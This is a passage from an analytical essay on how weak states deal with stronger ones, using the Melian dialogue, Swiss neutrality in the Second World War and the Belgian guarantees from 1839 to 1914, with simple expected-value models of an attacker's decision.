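Bosworth contrasts the Melian case with a speech that Euphemus, an Athenian envoy, gave the following winter in the Sicilian city of Camarina. Athens was at war with Syracuse, Camarina's powerful neighbour, and Euphemus had to convince the Camarinaeans that Athens would not enslave them. He appealed to Athenian self-interest rather than justice, arguing that Athens had its own reasons to keep its Sicilian allies independent, because it was too far away to hold them down and could not stay in Sicily without their help. Syracuse, he said, was close by and would threaten them if Athens left.

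The Camarinaeans were not wholly convinced and decided to help neither side. In this case the stronger power made the argument, but a weak state can use the same method. It has to name something that the stronger power gains from the weak state's independence and would lose by conquering it.

The Melians could have offered Athens more. Warships of the time had to land almost every day for water, food and sleep, so a promise to close the harbour to Sparta's ships would have had some value. A public payment might have answered the Athenian fear of looking weak. In the dialogue the Melians offered neither. They learned early in the debate that neutrality alone would not satisfy Athens, but their final proposal, in chapter 112, was again friendship, neutrality and a treaty. Athens might still have refused anything short of submission.

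### Whether the advice to surrender was sound

Readers since antiquity have condemned the Athenian envoys for their brutality. Bosworth defends them, pointing out that the Athenian assembly had already ordered the attack and that it punished generals who exceeded their instructions. The generals could not go home even if the Melians showed that the expedition was unjust. They could only ask for a surrender that would save lives on both sides, and in his view their envoys spoke harshly because the Melians needed to grasp the danger.

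Bosworth blames the refusal on the Melian leaders, who stood to lose their own power under Athenian rule. They kept the envoys away from ordinary citizens, some of whom might have preferred to submit. He also compares Melos with Carystus, a small city that refused to join a Persian invasion force in 490 BC. Its people watched the Persians ravage their land, then gave in and survived.

One reply to Bosworth uses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he will not return theirs unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A police officer could honestly give the same advice, taking the kidnapper's intentions as a fact, but the kidnapper cannot, because he is responsible for that fact and could change it by letting the child go. The envoys' position was similar to the kidnapper's. They told the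 Melians to deliberate carefully and choose well, but described their own invasion as the working of a natural law. They also spoke throughout of what "we" think and do, and never said that the assembly had left them no choice.

The same reply includes a charge of hypocrisy against the Athenians. In 480 BC they had refused to submit to a Persian force they believed was far larger than their own, and they boasted of it for generations. At Melos they called a similar decision foolish. Bosworth answers that the cases differ, because Athens had a powerful navy and many allies in 480 and could have moved its population overseas, while the Melians had no such options. His answer weakens the charge but does not remove it, because the Athenians later boasted of their daring against great odds, not of a careful estimate of the Greek fleet.

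The kidnapper example shows that the envoys had no standing to lecture the Melians, but not that the Melians were right to fight. A well-informed friend would probably also have told them to surrender, given the size of the Athenian force, the fate of Scione and the slim chance of Spartan help.

Such a friend would also have checked what the envoys said, since a power that makes threats has reason to exaggerate its strength and make its terms sound mild. The offer deserved some suspicion. According to Attic Inscriptions Online, Athens raised the tribute of Andros from 6 talents to 15, and that of Naxos from less than 7 to 15, between the 430s and 425/4. An island that agreed "merely" to pay tribute could not be sure how much it would owe later, another case of the commitment problem. Still, Naxos and Andros kept their people, unlike Melos.

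Bosworth's case against the Melian leaders is strongest on their secrecy, because they staked everyone's lives on a decision that ordinary citizens had no chance to discuss. Whether those citizens would have chosen differently is uncertain, since the main evidence is the Athenian envoys' taunt and the treachery late in the siege. The leaders' mistake also does not explain the massacre. The Melians had already surrendered, and the Athenians could have let them go, as they had let the people of Potidaea leave after an earlier siege.

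### Carney's use of the passage at Davos

On 20 January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, quoted the line about the strong and the weak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. President Trump was then threatening to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. Carney said that people were presenting the line as an inevitable law, and that many countries were responding by accommodating stronger powers in the hope that "compliance will buy safety", a hope he said was mistaken (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*, speech transcript).

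Carney addressed his advice to middle powers, states with real resources that still cannot match the strongest ones. He argued that a country that negotiates alone with a dominant power accepts what that power offers and competes with others to be the most accommodating. He wanted middle powers to reduce their dependence on the great powers, share the cost of doing so and form coalitions on particular issues. He also asked them to stop pretending that the rules-based order still worked as advertised, borrowing the Czech dissident Václav Havel's image of a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan he does not believe.

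The history only partly supports Carney's claim about compliance. Compliance failed the Baltic states, but it would probably have saved the Melians' lives at the cost of their independence. His point about negotiating alone has better support, since both Melos and the Baltic governments faced a stronger power without allies.

Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) praised Carney's speech as the best statement of its kind by a Western leader, but criticized its moral claims. It argued that his comparison with communist rule was wrong, because the United States had never forced its allies to profess belief in a rules-based order, and Germany had opposed the Iraq War without serious consequences. Carney had also said little about Chinese coercion, days after agreeing a "strategic partnership" in Beijing. The article described his actual policy as hedging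 and balancing, with values as an optional extra, and considered that sensible if he admitted it. But it doubted that middle powers would soon defend one another. When China pressured Japan over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, Europe and Canada did not show the clear solidarity that Carney's argument required.

### When an appeal to justice can work

The Melians appealed to justice before envoys who had no authority to call off the attack, and Sparta, their only likely protector, wanted to avoid a war. Their failure therefore does not show that such appeals are always useless.

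An appeal to third parties is more likely to bring help when the injustice also threatens them and they can reach the victim in time. Belgium's appeal to its treaty rights in 1914 carried weight because Britain had guaranteed Belgian neutrality and had its own reasons to keep Germany out. Finland's appeal to the League of Nations in 1939 had less effect because no member was willing to send an army on the League's behalf.

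The stronger power's public can also matter. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a rebellious ally, and to enslave the women and children. Many citizens had doubts overnight, and the assembly met again the next day and reversed the decision. Moral unease helped reopen the question, but Diodotus, who won the second debate, argued that a massacre would not serve Athenian interests. The Athenians still executed about a thousand of the rebels. A small state that hopes for such a reversal has to reach the people who can order it and give those who already feel uneasy a practical reason to change course.

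An appeal to fairness also carries more weight if the stronger power expects to need fair treatment or willing allies in the future. The Melians told Athens it would have such a need, but the danger seemed remote in 416. It no longer seemed remote by 405, when the Spartan commander Lysander expelled the Athenian settlers from Melos and brought the surviving Melians home to an island that now had a Spartan garrison and governor.

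## Staying neutral and keeping the duties of a neutral: Switzerland

When the Melians asked to stay neutral, no treaty set out what a neutral could expect. By 1939 such treaties existed, and Switzerland had been permanently neutral for more than a century. It escaped invasion in both world wars, but most of Europe's other neutrals were invaded in the second, including several that had followed the rules of neutrality at least as carefully.

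### How the great powers recognized Swiss neutrality

The Swiss cantons first officially declared their neutrality in 1674, for domestic as well as foreign reasons. The Swiss jurist Dietrich Schindler (1998), in *Neutrality and Morality*, points out that the Reformation had split them into Protestants and Catholics. If each side had gone to the aid of its fellow believers in other countries, Switzerland would have fallen apart.

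Switzerland's neighbours cared most about the routes through the Alps. None would have tolerated a rival controlling these routes, but each could accept a Switzerland that kept the others out. The historian Olivier Meuwly told Swissinfo that the powers that defeated Napoleon wanted a buffer to help contain France. In the earlier calculation, Swiss neutrality reduced V, the value of conquest, for every neighbour.

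On 20 November 1815 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia recognized Switzerland's permanent neutrality and guaranteed the inviolability of its territory. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *White Paper on Neutrality* (1993) quotes them as calling both "in the true political interest of all of Europe". They had agreed on this at Vienna earlier in the year, but then suspended the agreement until they had finally beaten Napoleon. According to King's Collections' *Swiss neutrality*, they did so partly to let their own armies enter Switzerland.

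Such an agreement among great powers resembles neutralization, but the Swiss government holds that Switzerland chose its status freely and may give it up without anyone's consent.

### What the law requires

In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague wrote much of the customary law of neutrality into two treaties. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* covers war on land.

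| Matter | Belligerents | The neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Must not violate it (Article 1) | May resist violations by force, which does not count as a hostile act (10) |
| Transit | Must not move troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across it (2) | Must not allow such movements (5) |
| Foreign soldiers | Must not recruit there (4) | Must intern troops that cross the border (11), but must leave escaped prisoners of war at liberty (13) |
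| Arms trade | May buy from private sellers | Need not stop private exports or shipments of arms to either side (7) |
| Restrictions on trade | – | Must apply any restriction to both sides alike (9) |
| Wounded soldiers | Must send no troops or war material on the same trains (14) | May let them through, under its own supervision (14) |

The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) covers ports and coastal waters. A warship of a country at war may normally stay in a neutral port for only 24 hours, but it may pass through neutral waters. Britain never ratified this convention or the 1907 convention on neutrality in land war, so in 1939 the rules applied mainly as customary law.

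Under the law of neutrality, private firms in a neutral country may sell weapons to a belligerent, but the neutral state itself may not supply them. Any restrictions the state places on private sales must apply equally to both sides. A neutral does not break this rule if its firms sell nearly all their arms to one side because the other cannot collect them.

### What a neutral does beyond the law

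The Swiss Federal Council's *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022) distinguishes the law of neutrality from neutrality policy. The policy is whatever a neutral state does, in peace and war, to convince other states that it will stay neutral. Each government can decide its own policy and change it.

Switzerland has often changed its neutrality policy. When it joined the League of Nations in 1920, it agreed to take part in the League's economic sanctions but not its military ones, and in 1935 it adopted some of the sanctions against Italy for invading Ethiopia. By 1938 the League had become ineffective, and Switzerland obtained the League Council's consent to drop sanctions altogether. The law of neutrality did not require Switzerland to adopt the sanctions or to drop them. It also neither requires nor forbids the sanctions Switzerland has imposed on Russia since 2022.

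A neutrality policy stricter than the law requires can be hard to keep. In April 1939 the Swiss government banned arms exports to belligerents, hoping to leave no doubt about its neutrality. Schindler writes that it dropped the ban shortly after the war began, under pressure from France and Britain, which had neglected their own armaments. Switzerland had almost no raw materials, and its government concluded that it could not obtain them without supplying weapons in return.

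The army had also reached a secret understanding with the French on joint defence if Germany attacked Switzerland. Such preparations did not break the law of neutrality, but they could make a neutral look like a future ally of one side. In June 1940, German troops in France found papers about the plan, which gave Hitler a possible pretext for attacking Switzerland.

### Mobilization and the Alpine redoubt

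*Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), by the Independent Commission of Experts, is the fullest account of Switzerland's conduct in the war. The Swiss parliament set up the commission in 1996, during a dispute over Nazi gold and unclaimed bank accounts, and gave it access to the archives of private companies. Most people call it the Bergier Commission, after its chairman, the historian Jean-François Bergier.

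Switzerland mobilized in September 1939 under General Henri Guisan. The army had too little heavy artillery and hardly any tanks or military aircraft. Its pilots nevertheless shot down several German planes that entered Swiss airspace in May and June 1940. Under Article 10 of the Fifth Hague Convention, a neutral state's use of force to defend its neutrality was not a hostile act, but Germany threatened retaliation, and Guisan ordered the pilots to stop.

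The fall of France in June 1940 left Switzerland almost surrounded by Germany and Italy. Guisan then moved most of the army away from the borders and the lowlands into a fortified area in the Alps, known as the redoubt. He announced the plan to his officers on 25 July at the Rütli, the meadow where by tradition the first cantons had formed their alliance. The government sent many soldiers back to farms and factories. The number on active service fell from about 450,000 in July to 150,000 in October.

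German staff officers drew up plans to invade Switzerland after defeating France, and in October 1940 they expected the Swiss to surrender quickly. Some Swiss shared that view. Colonel Eugen Bircher thought a single tank regiment could reach Bern, and an army report of August 1940 found that three-quarters of the troops no longer expected an order to fight. Hitler never gave the order to invade. The Commission found that popular fear of invasion was high in May 1940 and March 1943, when Germany posed little military threat, and surprisingly low in the summer of 1940, when the planning began.

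### Railways, arms and gold

Switzerland imported about half its food and nearly all its coal. After June 1940, almost everything it bought or sold abroad had to cross Axis territory, and the Commission's figures show that its trade quickly shifted toward the Axis.

| Year | Coal carried from Germany to Italy through Switzerland | Share of Italy's coal imports | Arms, ammunition and fuses sold to Germany | The same, to France and Britain |
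|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 4.8 million tons | 35% | 35 million francs | 61 million francs |
| 1941 | 5.8 million tons | 51% | 154 million francs | 0.6 million francs |
| 1942 | 5.1 million tons | 48% | 174 million francs | 4 million francs |
| 1943 | 3.3 million tons | 54% | 200 million francs | 0.4 million francs |
| 1944 | 2.5 million tons | 62% | 43 million francs | 0.1 million francs |

Before the war, most of Italy's coal came by sea. When the British blockade forced it onto the railways, up to 30 coal trains a day went through the Gotthard tunnel. The Commission found no evidence that deportation trains or organized transports of German troops crossed Switzerland, apart from transports of the severely wounded. Some weapons did cross the country as private freight, which was lawful.

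The authorities rarely checked what was in the wagons. They made only one systematic inspection, in July 1941 after a British complaint, and found nothing. The Commission accepts that they could not have searched every wagon, but points out that they could have made regular spot checks. It judges that the lax controls fell short of the care the law requires of a neutral.

Northbound trains through Switzerland became a problem after September 1943, when German troops occupied much of Italy and began to strip its factories. Swiss officials recognized this as plunder. They turned back used goods, such as dismantled machinery, and let new goods through, a crude rule but easy to apply. They tightened the limits in 1944 under Allied pressure and stopped transit completely in March 1945.

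Between 1940 and 1944 Switzerland exported arms, ammunition and fuses worth 980 million francs, about 14 per cent of all its exports. According to Swissinfo, 84 per cent of these arms went to Axis countries. Geography explains much of this imbalance, which did not in itself break the rule of equal treatment. But the Swiss government broke the law of neutrality by helping Germany, a belligerent, to buy weapons on credit. It advanced the money Germany owed Swiss exporters, part of which was for arms, and by 1944 Germany's debt exceeded a billion francs.

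Schindler, writing before the Commission had finished its work, concluded that Switzerland had kept the Hague rules with only minor exceptions. He counted the credits among these exceptions, but lending on this scale is hard to call minor. He also wrote that Switzerland had imported about five times as much war material from Germany as it sold there. The Commission's customs figures show only 23 million francs' worth of arms, ammunition and fuses imported from all countries, against 606 million exported to Germany. Switzerland also bought aircraft from Germany, which these figures exclude, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

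In the Commission's view, Switzerland contributed more to German armament before the war than it did through the wartime sales. In the 1920s and early 1930s, the Swiss authorities let German firms develop weapons in Switzerland that the Treaty of Versailles forbade them to develop at home.

The gold trade was useful to Germany because sellers in other neutral countries accepted Swiss francs. Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, sold gold to the Swiss National Bank for francs, then spent the francs on raw materials from countries such as Portugal. Portugal's central bank could exchange those francs for gold in Bern. Between 1940 and 1945 the National Bank bought German gold worth 1,231 million francs (about 286 million dollars at the official rate), and Swiss commercial banks bought another 101 million francs' worth. Almost four-fifths of the gold that the Reichsbank shipped abroad went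 through Switzerland.

The law of neutrality allowed a central bank to buy gold from a belligerent. But Germany had looted some of the gold it sold to the Swiss National Bank, including reserves of the Belgian central bank, and the Allies warned from early 1943 that they might demand its return. The National Bank agreed in March 1945 to stop most purchases, but made a new agreement with the Reichsbank the following month. Its defenders argue that it needed the gold to keep prices and the currency stable. It bought far more gold from the United States and Britain than from Germany, but they had acquired theirs lawfully.

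### Refugees

The Hague rules did not require a neutral to admit civilians fleeing persecution. On 13 August 1942 the Swiss police ordered border officials to turn back people who had fled "purely on racial grounds", which in practice meant Jews. The government had approved this policy while acknowledging that it might endanger the refugees' lives. Two weeks earlier a senior official, Robert Jezler, had reported that the news of the deportations was so terrible and reliable that sending people back could no longer be justified. Yet he recommended great restraint in admitting them.

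Switzerland gave refuge to about 60,000 civilians during the war, just under half of them Jewish. The Commission estimates that Switzerland turned back or deported more than 20,000 others. Names survive for 9,703 of these, and the rest of the estimate comes from anonymous records in which some people appear more than once. Swiss missions abroad also refused about 14,500 visa applications. Officials relaxed the policy from late 1943 but did not order the admission of all civilians in mortal danger until July 1944.

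Officials cited food shortages and national security as reasons for closing the border to refugees. The Commission found that food supply did not determine the policy and stressed a much older fear of foreigners, and particularly of Jews. Many Swiss protested, and the government eased the rules for a while. The policy did little to protect Switzerland from invasion, so it is hard to defend as necessary for neutrality.

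### Why Germany did not invade

Many Swiss credited their army with keeping Germany out. The army was weak on open ground, so p, Germany's chance of success, was very high. Guisan's plan to retreat to a mountain redoubt did not change that for the lowlands, where most people lived. But the plan could raise C, Germany's losses, by prolonging the war in the mountains. It could also lower V, the value of conquest, because a retreating army could destroy the tunnels that Germany wanted.

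Suppose that Germany has a 95% chance of winning a war against Switzerland (p = 0.95), would lose 20 by fighting (C = 20) and would gain 25 by leaving Switzerland alone (B = 25). Suppose also that Switzerland is worth 60 to Germany with its railways intact but 25 without them. With the railways intact, war is worth 0.95 × 60 − 20 = 37, so Germany does better by attacking. If the Swiss destroy the railways, war is worth only 0.95 × 25 − 20 = 3.75, so Germany does better by leaving Switzerland alone, even though it is just as likely to win.

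This threat may have influenced Germany before the Swiss army was ready to carry it out. The army only partly mined the tunnels, and not until the summer of 1942, but the Germans apparently believed from 1940 that they were already mined. The redoubt was still largely unbuilt in the months when German officers were planning an attack.

Switzerland's usefulness to Germany explains its survival in the later years of the war better than in 1940. Arms sales to Germany more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1941, and most of the gold trade came after that. Usefulness did not necessarily protect a country, since Germany also took coal and manufactures from the countries it occupied. Being useful raised B only where the usefulness depended on the country staying independent. The value of the gold trade most clearly depended on this, because sellers abroad would hardly have trusted the franc under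 German occupation. The value of the railways did only if the Swiss would have destroyed them in an invasion. German officials repeatedly told the Swiss how much they valued the transit route, and the Commission found that they ranked it above Swiss arms and almost level with Swiss financial services.

In the summer of 1940 Germany probably left Switzerland alone mainly because it had other plans. It had defeated France without advancing through Switzerland, Hitler still had to deal with Britain, and from September his attention turned to the east. Occupying Switzerland would have tied down divisions he wanted elsewhere, which is part of C. No enemy could have seized the country before he did.

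Switzerland was also lucky, because it had no control over Germany's timetable. Most Swiss expected Hitler to make their country a vassal or divide it up sooner or later. Had he defeated the Soviet Union, he would have had troops to spare and less need for Swiss francs. Swiss defence and trade gave him more reason to wait, but other countries' armies defeated Germany before he acted.

### What happened to the other neutrals of 1939

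Of the 21 European states that were neutral in September 1939, six stayed out of the war. This count includes Turkey but leaves out Italy, the Soviet Union and Europe's five microstates.

| Outcome | States | Attacker or occupier |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out (6) | Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey | – |
| Attacked or occupied (12) | Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Yugoslavia | Germany, joined in Yugoslavia by Italy and Hungary |
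| | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania | Soviet Union |
| | Greece | Italy, then Germany |
| | Iceland | Britain |
| Joined Germany (3) | Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania | – |

Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945 but did no fighting. Romania gave up territory to the Soviet Union under threat before it joined Germany.

Obeying the law of neutrality did not distinguish the neutral states that survived the Second World War from those that did not. Denmark and the Netherlands had kept to their neutrality, and Germany attacked them anyway. Spain and Portugal survived, although Spain let German submarines refuel in its ports and Portugal let Britain use bases in the Azores from 1943.

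Sweden made the clearest concessions. From July 1940 to August 1943 it let German soldiers on leave make about two million rail journeys between Norway and Germany. In June 1941 it also let a German division of about 15,000 men cross from Norway to Finland to join the attack on the Soviet Union. Both concessions broke the ban on troop transit. Switzerland never faced such a request, because Germany had other routes to Italy. Sweden's concessions raised B for Germany, and they carried little risk of a British attack because Germany already held Norway and Denmark.

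Armament predicts somewhat better which states stayed out of the war. Of the 18 states that did not join Germany in this way, nine mobilized more than 200,000 men at some point in the war, and four of those nine stayed out: Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. Of the nine with smaller forces, only Ireland and Portugal stayed out. The difference is suggestive, but the group is so small that two or three different outcomes would erase it. Belgium mobilized about 600,000 men and was still defeated in 18 days.

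Location best separates the neutrals that were invaded from those that survived. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands lay on Germany's chosen route into France. Denmark and Norway lay on its way to the Atlantic, and Finland and the Baltic states lay on the approaches to Leningrad. Most of the survivors were away from the main fronts. By the summer of 1940, Germany's enemies could no longer reach Sweden or Switzerland, so Germany no longer had to fear losing them to a rival.

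Neutral states that escaped attack also held strategic territory, so an attack should not be the only reason to call a place strategic. Planners on both sides wanted Gibraltar, which Germany could reach only through Spain, and British leaders wanted the use of Irish ports. But no power found the territory of these states both urgent to take and easy enough to seize.

Iceland's location mattered far more than its legal status. It had declared itself permanently neutral in 1918 and had no army. On 10 May 1940, a month after Germany occupied Denmark, British marines landed there to keep the Germans from landing first. The Icelandic government protested and then cooperated. Britain promised to leave after the war and not to interfere in the island's government, and its occupation was far milder than a German one would have been. But it still clearly violated neutral territory, on the same day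 that Germany invaded the Low Countries.

Britain had presented itself as the defender of small states. In December 1939 Winston Churchill, then head of the navy, wanted to mine Norwegian waters to stop German ore ships. He argued that small nations "must not tie our hands when we are fighting for their rights". Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, the day before Germany invaded Norway.

Norway had already had a warning in February, when a British destroyer entered its waters and boarded the *Altmark*, a German ship carrying British prisoners, while Norwegian patrol boats stood by. Norway protested to Britain, but Hitler concluded that Norway would not keep the British out and sped up his preparations to invade.

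## Relying on a guarantee: Belgium from 1839 to 1940

The great powers imposed neutrality on Belgium in 1839 and promised in return to uphold it, whereas Switzerland chose to be neutral and relied largely on its own army. The powers' promise helped keep Belgium out of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. It did not stop Germany from invading in 1914, but it helped bring Britain into the war, and the Allies restored Belgium in 1918. Germany invaded again in 1940, even though Belgium had guarantors then too.

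### The treaties of 1839

After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers united Belgium with the Netherlands as a barrier against France. The Belgians revolted in 1830, and the powers came to accept their independence. But none of the powers wanted a rival to control a country that bordered both France and Prussia and faced the Thames estuary, so they required it to be neutral.

The Netherlands rejected a first settlement in 1831. On 19 April 1839 Belgium and the Netherlands signed a treaty in London, and Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia signed matching treaties with each of them. Article 7 made Belgium "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and required it to observe that neutrality towards all other states (text reproduced on the website *Primary Documents*).

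Article 7 put a duty only on Belgium, though many accounts describe it as Britain's promise to defend Belgium. The guarantors made their promise in a separate clause. They placed the terms between Belgium and the Netherlands under their guarantee and declared them as binding as if they were in the guarantors' own treaties. The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia* repeated the wording of that declaration in 1870. The guarantors did not say what a guarantor had to do, how soon, or whether it had to act if the others refused.

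This omission had already caused trouble in 1832. The five powers had also promised to uphold the settlement of 1831, but when Belgium asked them to make the Dutch hand over territory, only Britain and France used force.

### Whether one guarantor must act alone

In 1867 France and Prussia nearly went to war over Luxembourg, and the powers agreed to make it neutral. Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, drafted a treaty in which the powers promised only to respect its neutrality. Prussia insisted on a "collective guarantee" as well, and Stanley reluctantly agreed.

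Less than two months after the signing, the prime minister, Lord Derby, told the House of Lords that Britain had promised little. According to Hansard, he said that a several guarantee binds each guarantor to do its utmost individually, while a collective guarantee binds them only as a group, so that none has to fight alone if they disagree. He noted that seven powers had guaranteed the Ottoman Empire "in common" in March 1856, and that three of them had signed a second treaty two weeks later to guarantee it "jointly and severally". They would not have needed the second treaty if the first had bound each of them separately.

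Lord Houghton objected that the only states likely to invade Luxembourg were themselves guarantors. If one guarantor's breach released all the others, the guarantee would lapse in the very case it was meant for. Earl Russell accepted Derby's reading of the law but thought Britain might still have a moral duty to act. He reported that Prussians were already saying it was useless to sign a treaty with England. The Spectator complained that such guarantees misled the public into supposing that they created some practical obligation.

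The wording of a guarantee can matter a lot. Suppose one of five guarantors attacks, and each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of being willing to fight. If all four must agree, the chance that help comes is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each must act on its own, the chance that at least one comes is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Real guarantors watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a small state is still much safer if it does not need all of them to agree.

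Derby told the Lords that Belgium had the stronger kind of guarantee, a "several" one, which bound each power individually. The historian Palo writes in *The Question of Neutrality and Belgium's Security Dilemma* that Belgian diplomats understood it the same way, but that considerable doubt remained in London until August 1914.

### How the guarantee held in 1870

France and Prussia went to war in July 1870. Both promised to respect Belgian neutrality as long as the other did. But that month *The Times* published a draft treaty from a few years earlier, under which France would have taken Belgium with Prussia's consent. Britain faced the possibility that two of Belgium's guarantors might divide it.

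The prime minister, William Gladstone, offered France and Prussia the same temporary treaty, and both accepted in August. If either sent troops into Belgium, Britain would use its army and navy to help the other defend the country, but it would take no part in the wider war. The treaties would expire a year after the peace, leaving only the 1839 arrangement in force.

Critics in Parliament thought the new treaties either useless or dangerous. The MP Ralph Bernal Osborne said they were superfluous if the old treaty was worth anything. According to Hansard, Lord Cairns argued in the Lords that Britain could not fight beside one army and stay out of its war. He also feared that a clever belligerent might manoeuvre its enemy into crossing the Belgian border, and thought that Britain should instead have approached Austria and Russia, the two neutral guarantors.

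The foreign secretary, Lord Granville, replied that he had consulted both Austria and Russia. Austria was willing to join if France and Prussia signed, while Russia wanted a wider understanding that would have brought Britain new obligations. Gladstone's main answer, in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, was that Britain might have had to act without assured support under the 1839 treaty, but was now certain of an ally. Granville put that ally's army at 500,000 or 600,000 men.

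Gladstone refused to accept that a guarantee bound every guarantor regardless of its position when the time came to act. He also based his case for defending Belgium on the interest Britain shared with the rest of Europe in preventing the "unmeasured aggrandizement" of any power, and on Belgium's record as a free and well-governed country.

Neither army invaded. According to Palo, both governments decided that the political damage, above all the loss of British goodwill, would outweigh any military advantage. He doubts that Britain could have intervened effectively without a continental ally, though the treaties were designed to supply one. Britain's threat was credible because it was specific and would have taken fairly little to carry out. Both sides could also comply easily, since neither's plan of campaign depended on crossing Belgium.

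### Why the guarantee did not deter Germany in 1914

By 1914 Germany's war plan depended on crossing Belgium. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once and wanted to defeat France before Russia was ready. Because France had fortified its border with Germany, Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff, planned in 1905 to go around the fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands. According to the National Archives, he thought Belgian neutrality did not matter because France would be beaten before other countries could organize a response.

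A guarantee lowers p and raises C more when the attacker thinks the guarantor is more likely to fight. Suppose that V, here the value of the route into France, is 60 and B is 10. If the guarantor stays out, p = 0.9 and C = 20, so an attack is worth 34. If the guarantor fights, p falls to 0.6 and C rises to 50, so an attack is worth −14. An attacker that sees a 60% chance of intervention expects an attack to be worth 0.4 × 34 − 0.6 × 14 = 5.2. This is less than B, so it leaves the country alone.

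Now suppose the attacker believes it will lose a larger war without this route, so that V = 100. An attack is worth 70 if the guarantor stays out and 10 if it fights. Even with a 90% chance of intervention, the expected gain is 16, so the attacker goes ahead. The guarantor's promise is as strong as before, but it no longer deters the attacker because the route is worth more to it.

On 31 July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said yes. The German foreign minister doubted that he could answer, because a reply might reveal part of Germany's campaign plan.

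Germany delivered an ultimatum in Brussels on 2 August and asked for an answer within twelve hours. The text, in the document collection *The Violation of Belgian Neutrality*, alleged that French troops were about to march through Belgium. If Belgium let the German army pass, Germany would pay for supplies and damage, leave when peace came, and guarantee the kingdom's independence. If Belgium resisted, Germany would treat it as an enemy.

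The Belgian government refused the next morning. It answered that France had promised to stay out, that Belgium would resist a French invasion too, and that acceptance would "sacrifice the honour of the nation". Letting the German army through would also have breached Belgium's duties as a neutral, given France cause to fight on Belgian soil and left the other guarantors little reason to help. Belgium's independence would then have depended on a promise from Germany, which was breaking an earlier one.

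King Albert at first asked Britain only for diplomatic support. German troops crossed into Belgium on 4 August, and Belgium then appealed to Britain, France and Russia for military help. Britain demanded that Germany withdraw and declared war that night. The British ambassador understood the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to say at their last meeting that Britain was going to war "just for a scrap of paper". Jotwell, a legal review site, points out that the phrase comes from the ambassador's recollection.

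### Whether Britain fought for the treaty

Grey made the case for intervention to Parliament on 3 August. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1914), he asked MPs to consider British interests, honour and obligations together. He argued that if Belgium lost its independence, the Netherlands would follow, and that if France were defeated, one power might control the coast opposite Britain. He also said that the navy had already promised to protect the French coast from the German fleet, so Belgium was not his only reason. One MP accepted that Britain might have to fight if Germany annexed Belgium, but not because Germany insisted on marching troops through it (Hansard, 1914).

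The historian Isabel Hull argues in *A Scrap of Paper* that the treaty mattered. In a review of the same title in the *London Review of Books*, Susan Pedersen writes that Hull considers Germany's invasion of Belgium a major reason Britain entered the First World War, not just a convenient justification. Part of Hull's evidence is that officials argued about international law at length in confidential meetings, where they had no public to impress.

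In *The Silence of the Law*, the law professor Eric Posner accepts that evidence but draws a weaker conclusion from it. In his view, most officials in every government obeyed the law when it helped them and evaded it otherwise. International law had developed during a century of British dominance and usually suited Britain. Posner concedes that law may still affect decisions at the margin.

Germany occupied Luxembourg on 2 August, and Britain did not go to war over it. *A Popular History of The Great War* reports that Grey had the British obligation to Luxembourg examined and found that it was only collective. Hansard's *The European Crisis* records a minister telling Parliament that the guarantee to Belgium was "not merely collective". This difference supports Hull, but the comparison fits Posner's view equally well, because Luxembourg also had no coast and mattered less to British security.

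Britain's decision to go to war was close. The cabinet was divided over whether to fight for France alone, but the invasion of Belgium persuaded most of the doubters, and only two cabinet ministers resigned. Without the treaty, Britain might well still have entered the war later, but probably not on 4 August or with so united a government. The lesson for a small state is to seek a guarantor with its own reasons to fight, and to treat the treaty as a way to make that guarantor decide sooner.

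### Why Germany spared the Netherlands

The Netherlands had no guarantee, and Germany did not invade it in 1914. Schlieffen had meant to cross the Dutch province of Limburg. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped that part of the plan in 1908, although it meant giving up five railway lines and squeezing his armies past the Belgian fortress of Liège.

Moltke had several reasons for not invading the Netherlands. The Dutch could mobilize about 200,000 men, and defeating them would take time that he needed for France. Britain might respond to an invasion by attacking up the river Scheldt towards Antwerp. He also expected a British blockade and wanted a neutral country through which Germany could import goods. The Dutch article *Waarom werd Nederland gespaard?* quotes him calling this a "windpipe".

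In Germany's calculation about the Netherlands, V was low because Germany had another route, C was high for a side operation, and B was high because of trade. The Netherlands supplied about half of Germany's agricultural imports in 1915 and 1916. Britain resented this trade, and Winston Churchill wrote in September 1914 that, for the navy, war with the Netherlands would be better than Dutch neutrality. But Britain could hardly invade a neutral country while fighting in the name of neutral Belgium, and an invasion would probably have left Germany in control of the Dutch coast.

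The Dutch improved their chances by enforcing their neutrality strictly and keeping their army mobilized, but they could not control Moltke's choice of route. The same policy failed in 1940, when German planners wanted Dutch territory.

### What Belgium received after the invasion

Help came too late to save most of the country. The Belgian army, with about 120,000 men in the field, delayed the Germans at Liège for several days. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, neither Britain nor France had planned a major effort in Belgium beyond the Ardennes, and the Belgians fought at Liège and Antwerp with only one British division in support. By November the Belgians held a small corner of Flanders behind flooded land, where they stayed for four years.

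According to the review site H-Soz-Kult, German troops killed 6,427 Belgian and French civilians, most of them in the first weeks of the invasion. The occupiers later conscripted about 120,000 Belgians for labour.

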